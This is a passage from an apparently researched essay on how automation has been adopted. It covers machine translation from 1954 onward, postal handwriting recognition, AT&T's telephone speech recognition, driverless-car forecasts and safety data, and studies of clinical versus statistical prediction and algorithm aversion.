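Generative AI fits only half of the definition so far, because it has raised productivity only slightly but has not replaced workers on a wide scale. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that found average time savings of about 3% and little effect on pay or employment. This small saving can be consistent with the much larger gains in experiments. If people use a tool for a seventh of their work and save 20% of the time on that part, they save about 3% overall.

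Acemoglu's own example, according to MIT Sloan, is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The attempt led to delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later called it a mistake. That case seems worse than so-so automation. A firm has good reason to remove a machine that costs more than the workers it replaced, but it will keep one that saves only 90 cents.

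## Machine translation, mail sorting and telephone speech recognition

Machines were in regular use for translation, mail sorting and telephone service decades before language models, even though the machines made far more mistakes than people did. They worked best where they passed difficult cases to a person, and worst where someone had to check all their output for mistakes.

### The 1954 translation demonstration

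On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that turned Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed them in, and the machine printed results such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, the Georgetown professor behind the project, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

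The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents, and the rules determined which to use from number codes on neighbouring items. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "angle" or "coal", and the computer chose "angle" before the ending *-a* and "coal" before *-ya*. Another rule swapped adjacent words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general".

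The team had picked the sixty or so sentences to suit these rules. None was a question or contained a negative. About twenty were on subjects other than chemistry, and Hutchins concludes that the team wrote dictionary entries specially for them. The English was smooth because the program could produce little beyond these prepared translations, so the demonstration was very weak evidence of how well it could translate Russian in general. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the old coding for a few months and abandoned it.

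### What ALPAC measured

Ten years later, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding this research. John Pierce, the Bell Labs sceptic, chaired it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

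In one of ALPAC's tests, 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian rated translated sentences from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear). Three human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and three machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant the reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. In another study, readers of unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing reduced the comprehension gap to 13%.

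The US Air Force was already using such a system, which became fully operational in February 1964. It translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, which people then corrected. ALPAC estimated that translating 11 million Russian words this way would cost about $400,000, compared with $240,000 from a government service that used part-time human translators. The Air Force's average document took 109 days, while the human service promised 50 pages in 15 days. Unedited machine output would have cost about $80,000, but ALPAC called its quality unsatisfactory. The users in Italy and Tennessee whom Church and Hovy described were happy with unedited output, so ALPAC's standard may have been too high for some readers.

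Editing machine translations was expensive because it took as long as translating from scratch. ALPAC had 23 translators do both, and they averaged 8.7 words a minute at each. The four fastest translators were 34% slower at editing, while the four slowest were 37% faster. Editors couldn't tell from the English alone which sentences were wrong. Only one of the 23 seldom needed to look at the Russian, and eight said they almost had to translate the text themselves.

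Even a better machine would have saved the government little money, because translators were already cheap and plentiful. All the government's translation cost about $13 million a year, and it had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research.

ALPAC printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside recent output and pointed out that the older ones were more readable. The argument was unfair because, as Hutchins objects, the 1954 sentences were a showcase. But the measurements of cost and speed don't depend on that comparison.

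American research on machine translation shrank quickly, and Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few institutions still had projects. ALPAC had recommended more work on computer aids for translators, but Hutchins (1996) complains that people often forget or misunderstand the report. In one small West German test that ALPAC described, translators without a computer-made glossary took 66% longer on average than those with one.

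### Translation after ALPAC

The Air Force carried on, and in 1970 it changed to a newer system, Systran, which the European Commission acquired in 1976. In Canada, the METEO system began translating weather bulletins from English into French in the late 1970s. The bulletins use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. METEO left sentences it couldn't analyse to a human translator.

Dostert's forecast is hard to grade because he didn't define "important functional areas". If edited translation from a single language counts, the forecast came true in 1964, five years after the later of his two dates. METEO's output needed much less editing, but the system arrived more than twenty years after the demonstration and translated only weather bulletins.

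Free translation on the web, beginning with AltaVista's Babel Fish in 1997, removed the editor. Readers got an instant rough version and took the risk of mistakes themselves. Many of them would never have paid a translator, but free translation did take some work from professionals. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) found that translator employment declined in parts of the United States where more people used Google Translate. The full study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey covers 695 local labour markets from 2010, when the app came out, and uses a statistical technique meant to separate the app's effect from other local differences.

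More recent figures are worse for translators. In 2026, the Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that translators' share of American employment was almost 20% below its peak, and that their typical wages were consistently below those in the economy as a whole. The article attributes the profession's earlier slowdown in growth to Google Translate and its current decline to newer AI products. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but national totals can't rule out other causes.

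Pay for editing machine translations was already a problem in ALPAC's experiment. Of the 20 translators who answered a question about pay, eleven would have edited for less than their usual rate, including six who would have accepted half or less. At their measured speeds, ten of the eleven would have earned less per hour. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes poorly paid editing jobs that clients now impose on translators, and anecdotal reports of people leaving the industry. But it also finds that technology-related employment in the language industry looks healthy.

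According to *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025), translators who do more editing feel less suited to their jobs and consider their pay less fair. Editing may be the cause, but translators who were willing to do it also tended to have less than ten years' experience, which could explain part of the difference. In *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), several of the 19 professionals interviewed worried that AI tools were encroaching on the human work of checking a translation.

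### Reading addresses on envelopes

Character recognition offered much larger savings than translation. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* gives the cost of sorting 1,000 letters as more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. ALPAC noted in 1966 that character recognition was already receiving heavy research support for uses such as the post office, but in the 1990s the US Postal Service's machines could still read fewer than half of the addresses that went through them (USPS, 2024).

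Mailing Systems Technology's *Becoming More Clear* explains how the Postal Service dealt with letters that the first sorting machine couldn't read. The machine sent a picture of the envelope to a second computer. About half an hour later the letter went through again, and a fluorescent barcode matched it to the address the second computer had worked out. If every computer failed, the picture went to a remote encoding centre, where a person typed in the address. USPS's *Remote Encoding Centers* adds that this person often needed only a few keystrokes, because the screen could show whatever the computer had read.

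Handwriting was the hardest part of sorting mail by machine. The second computers were sorting only 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997, according to Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999). New software from the State University of New York at Buffalo was tested at 20 sites in late 1996 and reached the whole country during 1997. Mailing Systems Technology reports that it quickly raised the rate to 23%, and by July 1999 the rate was about 53%. It was nearly 98% when only two encoding centres remained, according to a New York Times article quoted by TAB Service.

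At a read rate of 23%, the computer rejected the other 77% of letters and people found the addresses, so those letters weren't sent to the wrong place. If every letter costs half a cent to run through the machine and people sort the rejects by hand at 5.5 cents each, 1,000 letters cost $5 + $42.35 = $47.35, compared with $55 without the machine. The break-even read rate is 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%. This calculation ignores misread addresses, which do send letters to the wrong place, but it also ignores the savings from typing an address instead of sorting the letter by hand.

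The machine's failures created a lot of work at first. The first encoding centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and within three years there were 55, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). Their workers processed 19 billion images in 1997, about 52 million a day. As the software improved, the Postal Service closed 30 centres between September 1999 and the end of 2001, and five more in 2002, according to USPS's *Postal Operations*. Since 2014 only Salt Lake City has remained. It has more than 730 staff, who process about 2.3 million images a day, according to Postal Times. That is 96% less than all the centres handled in 1997, partly because people send fewer handwritten letters.

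Officials had expected the Salt Lake City centre, where workers read addresses on mail, to operate for ten years. Most of the other centres lasted about that long, but Salt Lake City, the last one left, was still open after thirty. Its remaining workers get the addresses that are hardest to read.

### Five words on the telephone

Pierce was as doubtful about speech recognition as about translation. In 1969 he argued that it was futile, because understanding speech requires knowledge of language and everyday life that no machine had. Wilpon (1994), in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, agreed that no machine could yet transcribe natural speech as well as a trained stenographer. But Pierce had not foreseen that a machine could be useful even if it recognised only a few words. By 1994 AT&T, where Wilpon worked, was using such a machine to handle telephone calls.

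Callers needed an operator when, for example, they wanted someone else to pay or wanted to charge a card. Operators in the Bell System, the telephone network that AT&T ran until 1984, handled more than 4 million such specially billed calls on an average business day, according to *Stored Program Controlled Network*. In 1985 AT&T began studying whether a computer could take some of them. The computer would have a vocabulary of five items: four types of call (collect, calling card, person-to-person and bill to a third number) and "operator", which callers would say to reach a person.

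Early trials in 1986 and 1987 went well, but about 20% of responses included something besides the expected word, such as background noise or "I want to make a collect call please". Many speech recognisers of the time assumed that people would say only the expected words. In 1990 AT&T developed "wordspotting", which picks out an expected word and ignores the rest. In later field trials, the system automated about 95% of the calls that were suitable for it.

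Other companies had introduced even simpler speech recognition systems earlier. Since 1981, customers of Japanese banks had been able to check their accounts by speaking digits and six control words. In 1989 the American telephone company Ameritech began using a system that only had to recognise "yes", "no" and a few synonyms when it asked people whether they would accept a collect call. New England Telephone's system took 20,000 calls a day from early 1990, but *The VOIS project in retrospect* (Ortel and Yashchin, 1993) reports that newer switching equipment had almost removed the need for it within three years.

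AT&T announced its national system in March 1992 and planned to start installing it that June. If a caller said "operator" or something the computer didn't recognize, a live operator came on the line. This didn't catch every error. In the Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992), consultant Lauren Weinstein predicted that the computer would hang up on someone who answered "I don't know", presumably because it would mistake "know" for "no". AT&T responded to such doubts by citing its own field tests, in which about four in five users rated the system good or excellent.

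The operators' union was more worried about rare emergencies. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* reports that operators had recently given first-aid instructions to parents whose babies were choking. AT&T replied that people in a crisis would dial 911 or the local operator, and that the computer answered only when someone had dialled a long-distance number.

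AT&T expected to eliminate 3,000 to 6,000 of its 18,000 operator jobs by the end of 1994 and to close 21 of its 31 operator offices. It offered displaced workers other jobs, training and up to 104 weeks' severance pay. Wilpon cites an estimate that the system would be automating over a billion calls a year by the end of 1993. At that volume, a failure rate of 5% comes to roughly 50 million calls a year, so AT&T still needed many operators.

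### How the three compare

| | Translation | Handwritten addresses | Operator calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration or trial | 1954 | Late 1996 | 1986 |
| Start of routine use | 1964 (US Air Force) | 1997 | 1992 |
| Time between them | 10 years | About 1 year | About 6 years |
| Early performance | Unedited text rated about 5 out of 9 | 23% read | About 95% of suitable calls completed |
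| Human help | Editor corrected all the text | Person typed in unread addresses | Operator took over difficult calls |
| Volume | About 100,000 words a day | Billions of letters a year | Over a billion calls a year |

The ten years for translation and the one year for handwriting are counted from different stages of development. The 1954 demonstration used a few dozen chosen sentences, while the 1996 trial tested nearly finished software on real mail. Handwriting recognition took more than thirty years if counted from the research that ALPAC mentioned. A successful field trial is therefore a much better sign that routine use is near than a successful demonstration is.

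The mail and telephone systems had narrow tasks, and most of their errors did little harm. A misread envelope usually meant a late letter, and a misheard caller could try again. Volumes were also large enough that saving a few cents each time justified heavy spending. General scientific translation had none of these advantages. METEO had a narrow task and a steady supply of similar text, which probably explains why it did so much better.

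The three systems differed most in how people dealt with the machine's failures. Postal workers saw only the addresses the computers had failed to read, and AT&T operators got only the calls the computer couldn't handle, so each improvement in recognition directly reduced the human work. The Air Force's editors had to check every sentence, including the correct ones, so a moderate improvement in the translations would have saved them much less time.

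People adopted all three of these systems, so they can't show how often similar ones fail. Office dictation software, whose users had to find every mistake themselves, is one that failed.

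## Driverless cars: promised dates, safety and actual use

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which tasks computers would take over from people. They expected driving in traffic to remain human work. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), they used the example of a truck driver turning left against traffic.

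Levy and Murnane argued that a computer can replace a person only if programmers can put the necessary information into a usable form and express the processing as rules. The rules can be deductive, as in a machine that issues boarding passes, or inductive, as in a neural network fitted to past cases. A driver making a left turn takes in the street, the pavement, the brake pedal and the steering wheel at once. They doubted that anyone could represent all this for a computer or work out the rules a driver follows.

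Road tests soon contradicted the 2004 book. In March 2004 the best vehicle in a desert race organised by DARPA, an American military research agency, covered just over 7 miles of a 150-mile route. But five vehicles finished the race the next year, and in 2007 six teams completed a course on which they had to obey traffic rules. Google announced its self-driving cars in 2010. In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) nevertheless call the 2004 book by far the best work on the subject when it came out. The economist Daniel Susskind uses driving to illustrate how economists who divide jobs into tasks have often underestimated machines.

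Levy and Murnane gave no date and wrote only that tasks such as driving could not be reduced to rules "at least today", so their forecast has no signed error. They described the inductive rules that driverless cars rely on heavily, but wrongly thought that driving was beyond such rules.

### Promised dates

Companies made the opposite mistake. The table lists six public promises. Where a promise is still unmet, the error is counted to the end of 2026.

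| Who and when | Promise | Outcome | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, at the signing of California's driverless-car law, September 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in the cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | +3 |
| Nissan, company announcement, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | None | At least +6 |
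| Ford, company announcement, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels, in volume, for ride-hailing in 2021 | None; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | At least +5 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, in an essay, September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Not reached | At least +5 |
| General Motors, to investors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 | +3 for the first paid rides |
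| Elon Musk of Tesla, to investors, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A few taxis in Austin from June 2025, with an employee in each | +5 for the first few cars |

Brin's promise was kept, on a lenient reading, because Waymo began giving selected members of the public rides in April 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. The other promises are hard to count as kept. But these are famous promises by people who wanted investors or customers, so informed opinion was probably more accurate. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, did much better. According to *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017), a blog summary of a Boston Globe article, he thought safe left turns would take five to ten years to perfect, or until 2022 to 2027. Rodney Brooks also did better in his 2018 scorecard, though mostly by giving dates before which developments would not happen.

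*RoboTruckers* (2021), a draft book chapter on automation in trucking, cites the International Transport Forum's forecast that Europe and the United States will need 50 to 70% fewer truck drivers by 2030. The chapter argues that change will be much more gradual, partly because drivers also inspect, repair and load their trucks.

### Why service came so long after the demonstrations

In 2016 a self-driving truck carried 50,000 cans of beer 120 miles across Colorado. *RoboTruckers* reports that a safety driver, four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks accompanied it.

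A vehicle can complete a demonstration, even without an escort, and still fail far too often for daily use. Suppose it meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles on average. It will complete a 120-mile trip without trouble about 89% of the time, but a fleet of these vehicles driving a million miles a week will get stuck about 1,000 times a week.

City streets produce many situations that are hard for driverless cars to interpret. The Rockefeller Foundation describes how Google's early cars had trouble telling pedestrians who were about to cross from those standing at a crossing to wait for a friend. Such cases are rare on easy roads in good weather. Fortune (2015) reported the view of two researchers, Sivak and Schoettle, that practice in good conditions makes a teenager better at driving in bad ones but doesn't do the same for a driverless car. Caution doesn't solve the problem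 either. Robohub (2018) reported that Waymo's neighbours in Chandler, Arizona, were tired of its vans hesitating at a left turn near the company's office, and that several said they hated the vans.

Companies also had to drive hundreds of millions of miles to find out whether the cars were safe. If a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls below 5% when *rn* reaches about 3. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would reach that point after 250 million miles. Showing a small improvement on that rate takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that existing test fleets could need tens or even hundreds of years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators. Waymo considered this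 enough to detect moderate to large differences, but only in minor collisions.

Waymo also prepares each city separately. It maps the streets in detail and tests its cars there before it admits the public.

When a driverless car can't handle a situation, a person can help from a distance. Driverless Future's *The left turn problem for self-driving cars has surprising implications* gives the example of a car that meets a police officer directing traffic by hand, sends its camera pictures to a control centre and requests guidance. The Postal Service handled unreadable addresses in much the same way, but a letter can wait half an hour for an answer, which is too long for a car in the middle of a junction. Remote help can also use up much of the saving in labour. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff had to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles.

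The vehicles are expensive. If a car and its sensors cost $150,000 and last 300,000 miles, they cost 50 cents a mile before charging, cleaning, insurance and remote staff. If half the miles are empty, that becomes a dollar for each mile with a passenger. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles empty. Human taxi drivers also drive empty miles, so only part of this extra cost is a disadvantage for driverless cars.

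### Service in late 2026

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. Its service covers 14 cities by one count (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 13 metropolitan areas by another (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October the company announced an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

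The best figures come from California, because companies must report their rides to the state's regulator. Hubbard reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, a state record, or about 51,000 a day. National totals are less certain because Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes. If the figure of 4 million monthly trips in Herger's title is right, California accounts for a bit more than a third of them. A software recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 cars, a rough guide to the fleet's size at the time. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025.

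Adoption is still tiny when measured by distance. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Even if Waymo drives 500 million miles in 2026, more than twice its total up to February, it will account for only about 0.015% of that distance.

Several competitors have left the business. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Cruise's exit followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

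### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed comparisons come from Waymo's own researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the types of crash that driverless cars have, summarises two of them. The first, by Kusano and colleagues (2024), covers 7.1 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes that police recorded.

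The second study, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and divides the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, the kind of place Levy and Murnane had chosen as their hard case. Injury crashes of this type fell by 96% (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). Crashes of all types with a suspected serious injury fell by 85%, but there were so few that the interval runs from 39 to 99%.

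Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers from the same areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The injury figure is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo could have had only two by chance even if its long-run average were about 7, so the true reduction could be as small as 72%.

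The human benchmark is open to several objections:

- Companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the federal regulator, while people often don't call the police after a scrape. Researchers therefore have to guess which of Waymo's crashes the police would have recorded. This matters most for the 55% figure and much less for injuries and insurance claims.
- Waymo's cars are new, and many human drivers have old ones. Against recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions in claims were 86 and 90%, so this explains very little.
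- The average human record includes drunk and exhausted drivers. That is the right comparison for predicting road deaths, but a sober, careful person gains less from switching than the average suggests.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data. If all crashes fall by 80% and intersection crashes fall by 96%, the share of crashes at intersections drops to a fifth of what it was. This method can't measure how often cars crash, but it supports the finding that crashes fell most at intersections.

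A low average can also leave out harm that people care about. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that 11 of 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with a great many emergency calls. They also warn that robotaxis could draw passengers from public transport, which is much safer than any car. Members of the public who wrote to California's regulator complained of erratic driving and broken traffic rules, according to an analysis of their comments, *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023). Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make the same kinds of mistakes.

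Waymo's record is also a poor guide to other companies' safety. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found about 14 crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and about 59 and 64 for Cruise under its two permits. Cruise's rates were well above their benchmark for human drivers, while Waymo's was below it. But Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, and 14 crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate from 8 to 23 per million miles.

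Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, a distance over which average American drivers would have about 2.4 deaths. If Waymo were only as safe as those drivers, it would still have about a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death.

### Admitting cars early or waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation asked how many lives it would cost to wait for nearly perfect cars. In *The Enemy of Good* they compared admitting cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90% safer. Across 500 sets of assumptions, waiting never saved more lives in the long run. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of them:

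| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simpler calculation shows where the difference comes from. The lives saved in a year are

*D* × *s* × *g*,

where *D* is the number of deaths without driverless cars, *s* the share of miles they drive, and *g* how much safer they are. If *D* stays at 37,000, and *s* and *g* rise in straight lines between the dates in the table, the early policy saves about 780,000 lives and the late one 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growing traffic, but the ratio is almost the same.

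Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still imperfect. Nearly all the benefit of starting early comes from having more good cars on the road later. The result therefore depends on assuming that adoption takes decades and can't start until the cars are on sale, and that cars improve faster once many people use them. RAND explains that its model takes both assumptions as inputs and doesn't predict either. If testing alone could make cars 90% safer by 2035, waiting until then would save about 530,000 lives in the simpler calculation, closing roughly a third of the gap.

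Kalra and Groves thought such rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible. Waymo's record makes it look more plausible, since its cars already had 80% fewer injury crashes when they had driven only 7.1 million miles without a driver. But even in that case earlier adoption saves lives, so the main conclusion survives. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the report.)

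### How safe people want the cars to be

The early policy also depends on people being willing to ride in a car that is only 10% safer. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans. They asked half of them how much safer than average a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would use it, and the other half the same about a human driver. Only 11% of the first half would ride in a self-driving taxi that was 10% safer. People in both halves also rated their own driving highly, and the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who thought they were safer drivers wanted a self-driving car to be safer before they would ride in it.

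In a later experiment by Shariff and colleagues with 1,925 people, those asked about a self-driving car wanted it, on average, to be safer than 79% of drivers. Those asked about a human driver wanted that person to be safer than 68%, so people wanted a much better than average driver even when the driver was human. The researchers had first told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants rated themselves lower and became less demanding about human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

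These answers weaken the case for the early policy less than they seem to, partly because the first buyers only have to be a small minority. In the simpler calculation, driverless cars account for 11% of miles after five and a half years, and by then they are 39% safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked about hypothetical cars, and that people may behave differently with real ones. In a survey cited by *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), 60% of American motorists said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles, yet Waymo has found passengers for over a million rides a month in California alone.

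A stronger objection is that early crashes could turn the public against the whole technology. People seem to react especially badly when something meant to protect them does harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Kalra raised the same objection to her own result, warning that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt". She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

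In the simpler calculation, if a backlash kept driverless cars off the market until 2050 and adoption then took thirty years, the early policy would save only about 180,000 lives. Waiting until 2040 would be better only if the chance of such a backlash was above about 63%. That threshold would be higher if the late policy could also provoke a backlash.

So far there have been two serious tests. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bike across the street, the first time a self-driving vehicle had killed a pedestrian (Evans 2018, *Self-driving cars can't be perfectly safe*). The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to a poll that Shariff and colleagues cite. Arizona banned Uber from further tests, and the head of the Center for Auto Safety said the crash had set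 back public confidence by "years if not decades". But Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Arizona two and a half years after the crash. After the Cruise crash in 2023, California suspended Cruise but let Waymo continue. Waymo, the main competitor in both cases, kept growing.

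## Why accurate machines are refused: expert judgement and radiology

Many people want a driverless car to be far safer than an average driver before they will ride in it. Professionals have been just as reluctant to use statistical formulas, even in fields where the formulas predict at least as well as the experts do.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled from Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,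 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, believe this was the first comparison of expert predictions with mechanical ones.

A 1941 study by the psychiatric researcher Wittman found a much larger gap. She scored patients with schizophrenia on 30 items to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. Across all 343 patients, her scale was right about 81% of the time and the hospital's psychiatrists about 45%.

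Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 of these studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. After one study was later corrected, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in every one. William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failures and football results, and published the full analysis in 2000. By Grove and Meehl's count, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly" meant a gap at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct.

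Nearly half the results are therefore ties, a weaker finding than the usual summary that formulas beat experts. But a formula is usually cheaper, so a tie is enough to justify using it. In most of the studies the experts also had more information than the formula.

The formula's main advantage seems to be consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each of 29 clinicians' readings of personality tests. Every formula diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the same weights every time.

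Grove and Meehl suggest six reasons why most practitioners ignored this evidence. They think poor scientific education mattered most. The others are fear of losing work, professional pride, attachment to theories, a belief that formulas dehumanise patients, and a general dislike of computers outdoing people. These reasons are guesses by two committed advocates of formulas, who did not measure any of them.

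A more respectable reason is what Meehl called the broken-leg problem. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should overrule the formula. Grove and Meehl accept that the objection is plausible. But if experts were good at spotting such cases, their extra information should have helped them beat the formula in more than 8 of the 136 studies. Experts probably see exceptions more often than they occur.

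### Trust after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments to find out whether people dislike formulas from the start or turn against them later. In the first, 361 people played the role of university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

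People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it predicted better than people did in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' results, and 90 to 97% larger when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Participants who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, though 83% of them had seen it do better.

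The model missed a student's rank by 23 percentiles on average, so it was reasonable for participants who saw its errors to lose some confidence in it. But their own predictions missed by about 27, and seeing this had little effect on their confidence in themselves. In most of the experiments, people who had seen the model's predictions were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, and most people with equal confidence chose the human.

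Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found a simple remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they told people the model's average error and then let some of them adjust its predictions. The table gives the share who chose the model.

| Task | No changes allowed | Small changes to every prediction | Any change to 10 of 20 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' maths results, in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
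| Airline passengers by state, online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Students' maths results, online | 47% | 68% (up to 2 percentiles) | Not tested |

In the third experiment, 71% of people chose to use the formula when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and almost as many did when the limit was 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles made changes of only 1.3 on average, which can hardly affect accuracy. Larger changes can, but in the airline task people who could freely change ten predictions did no better overall than those who could change none. An employer who wants staff to use a formula should therefore let them adjust its predictions slightly.

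Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, told them that the answer might be 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Half heard that the figure came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The measure was

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

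In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, people revising their estimates moved on average 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards advice from other people. Someone who first guessed a weight of 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would typically have moved to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm, but only to 149 if it came from other people. When the team asked researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

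The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform also tended to choose it. Participants in Logg's own experiments had not seen the algorithm make errors, and were comparing its judgement with that of strangers. Their preference for it weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

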